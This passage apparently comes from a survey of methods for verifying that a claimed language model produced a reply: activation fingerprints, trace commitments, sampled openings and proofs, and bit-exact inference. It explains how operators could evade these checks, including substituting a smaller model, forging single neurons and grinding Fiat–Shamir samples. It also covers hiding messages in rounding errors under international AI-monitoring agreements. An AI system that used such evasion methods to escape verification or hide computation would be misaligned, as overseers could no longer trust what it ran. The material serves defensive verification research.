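Smaller changes can stay within the tolerance. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference, and they expect slight retraining or minor changes to a prompt to be hard to detect. They did not test compressing the model's stored intermediate results, which providers do to save memory.

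A more serious gap is that the fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. As with a FlashProve proof of the last token alone, an operator could have a smaller model write the reply and then run the advertised model over it once. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and the same trick would work for a reply that the operator wrote by hand. A checker can make this harder by also testing whether the model would plausibly have chosen each token. *INTELLECT-2*, which trained a model on text generated by machines its organisers did not control, used validators that check the sampling as well as the fingerprints. The project rewarded valid batches and penalised invalid ones. Validators can check a random selection, because the machines' owners don't know which batches they will pick.

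Fingerprints still work when every server colludes, provided the checker is honest and independent. The checker needs all the weights and a GPU, so a client of a model with secret weights has to rely on someone else to check. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove the need for a GPU. It reports that its method adds 0.97% to the server's time on LLaMA2 and that checking takes 0.12% of inference time.

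Any tolerance also leaves room for hidden activity. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, considers how rival nations might monitor an agreement to restrain AI development. The owner of a monitored computer could hide messages in the rounding errors, or modify the software to make time for unreported computation. Statistical checks limit how much the owner can hide but cannot eliminate it.

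Cankaya proposes removing the tolerance. On the same type of GPU with the same software, settings and batch size, repeated runs gave identical bits, except in a few routines for compressed models where the order of additions depends on timing. A server therefore needs to report its setup once and its batch size for each pass. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces, bit for bit, the results of several generations of Nvidia GPUs. These results could also reduce the computation needed for refereed delegation, since two servers with matching setups could use ordinary fast software.

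### Opening a few entries of the trace

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) designed a check for a client who has only a commitment to the weights. The server records the value of every neuron, commits to this trace with a Merkle tree, and sends the commitment with its answer. The client picks a random path through the network, from an output neuron back to the input, with one neuron in each layer. For each neuron on the path, the server opens the weights and the values that feed into it, and the client recomputes the neuron. For the neuron in the first example, the client would receive the inputs 7 and 5 and the weights 3 and 2, and check that the recorded sum is 31.

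For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.44 milliseconds. On the same computer, zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to make a full proof, about 67,000 times as long as the commitment. The openings total about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM's proof, and they reveal some of the weights.

The check works well against an operator who runs another model and commits to its trace, because most neuron values in that trace don't fit the published weights. Even Llama 2's base and chat versions, whose weights are very similar, gave measurably different values. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge traces. In one attack they swapped the scores of the most and least likely tokens and searched for intermediate values to match, but every attempt left a detectable discrepancy.

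A more careful cheat could alter a single neuron. A random path passes through a given neuron in a layer of N neurons with probability 1/N, so one path catches this cheat with probability at most 1/N, where N is the width of the widest layer. If N is 4,096, the width of the main layers in this Llama model, the chance is 0.024%. Over k replies that the operator falsifies in this way, with one new path for each, the chance of catching at least one is

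1 − (1 − 1/4,096)^k.

| False replies checked | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024% |
| 100 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 21.7% |
| 2,839 | 50% |
| 12,270 | 95% |

A large enough penalty might deter a company that cheats every day, because it would eventually get caught, but an operator who falsified one patient's prediction would almost certainly get away with it. Checking 100 paths for one reply would raise the chance of detection to only 2.4%, and the openings could total 340 megabytes, more than twice the size of Sable's full proof for 4,096 tokens. Anchuri and colleagues leave security against arbitrary cheating with language models as an open problem.

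*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) combines sampling with full proofs. The server divides the computation into chunks, commits to the values passed between them, and proves a random selection of chunks. It always includes the first and last chunks, which ties the proof to the prompt and the reply. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the server proved these two chunks plus three of the other 161. If one of those 161 is false, an audit catches it with probability 3/161, or 1.9%, so it takes 37 independent audits to reach a 50% chance and 160 to reach 95%. Combining several clients' requests in one proof saves work but gives only one chance to catch a cheating server, however many clients share the proof.

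In both schemes, the random choice must be made outside the server after the commitment, because the Fiat–Shamir transform would let the operator retry in private until the sample missed the false part. With the 70-billion-parameter settings, an operator with one false chunk would need 1.02 attempts on average. Lim and Yong timed each attempt at 12.5 milliseconds on the much smaller GPT-2.

Their proof for the 70-billion-parameter model took 1,259 seconds on a large CPU machine for a text of at most eight tokens. Two months later, Sable fully proved 4,096 tokens from a model about half as large in 92.5 seconds on a GPU. The hardware differs too much for a direct comparison, but sampled proofs are losing part of their advantage as full proofs get faster.

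| Method | Cost | Who must be honest | What the checker must hold | If all the servers collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refereed delegation | Three to four times ordinary inference | One server | The model's structure and a commitment to its weights | The client accepts their lie |
| Optimistic schemes | Close to ordinary inference, plus a wait of about a week | One challenger who recomputes the result | The weights, to recompute the result | A lie stands unless an outsider objects |
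| Trusted hardware | Close to ordinary inference | The chip maker and everyone with physical access | The maker's certificate and the expected software's hash | The answer is correct unless they break a chip |
| Fingerprints (TOPLOC) | 258 bytes per 32 tokens and one pass by the checker | The checker | All the weights and a GPU | Large changes fail, small ones may pass |
| Sampled openings | Milliseconds and 3.4 MB | Nobody | A commitment to the weights | Another model fails, but a careful forgery usually passes |
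| Sampled proofs | 21 minutes for 70 billion parameters on CPUs | Nobody | A commitment to the weights | One false chunk passes 98% of the time |
| Full proofs | 70 to 95 times ordinary inference | Nobody | A commitment to the weights | A false answer fails, except with tiny probability |
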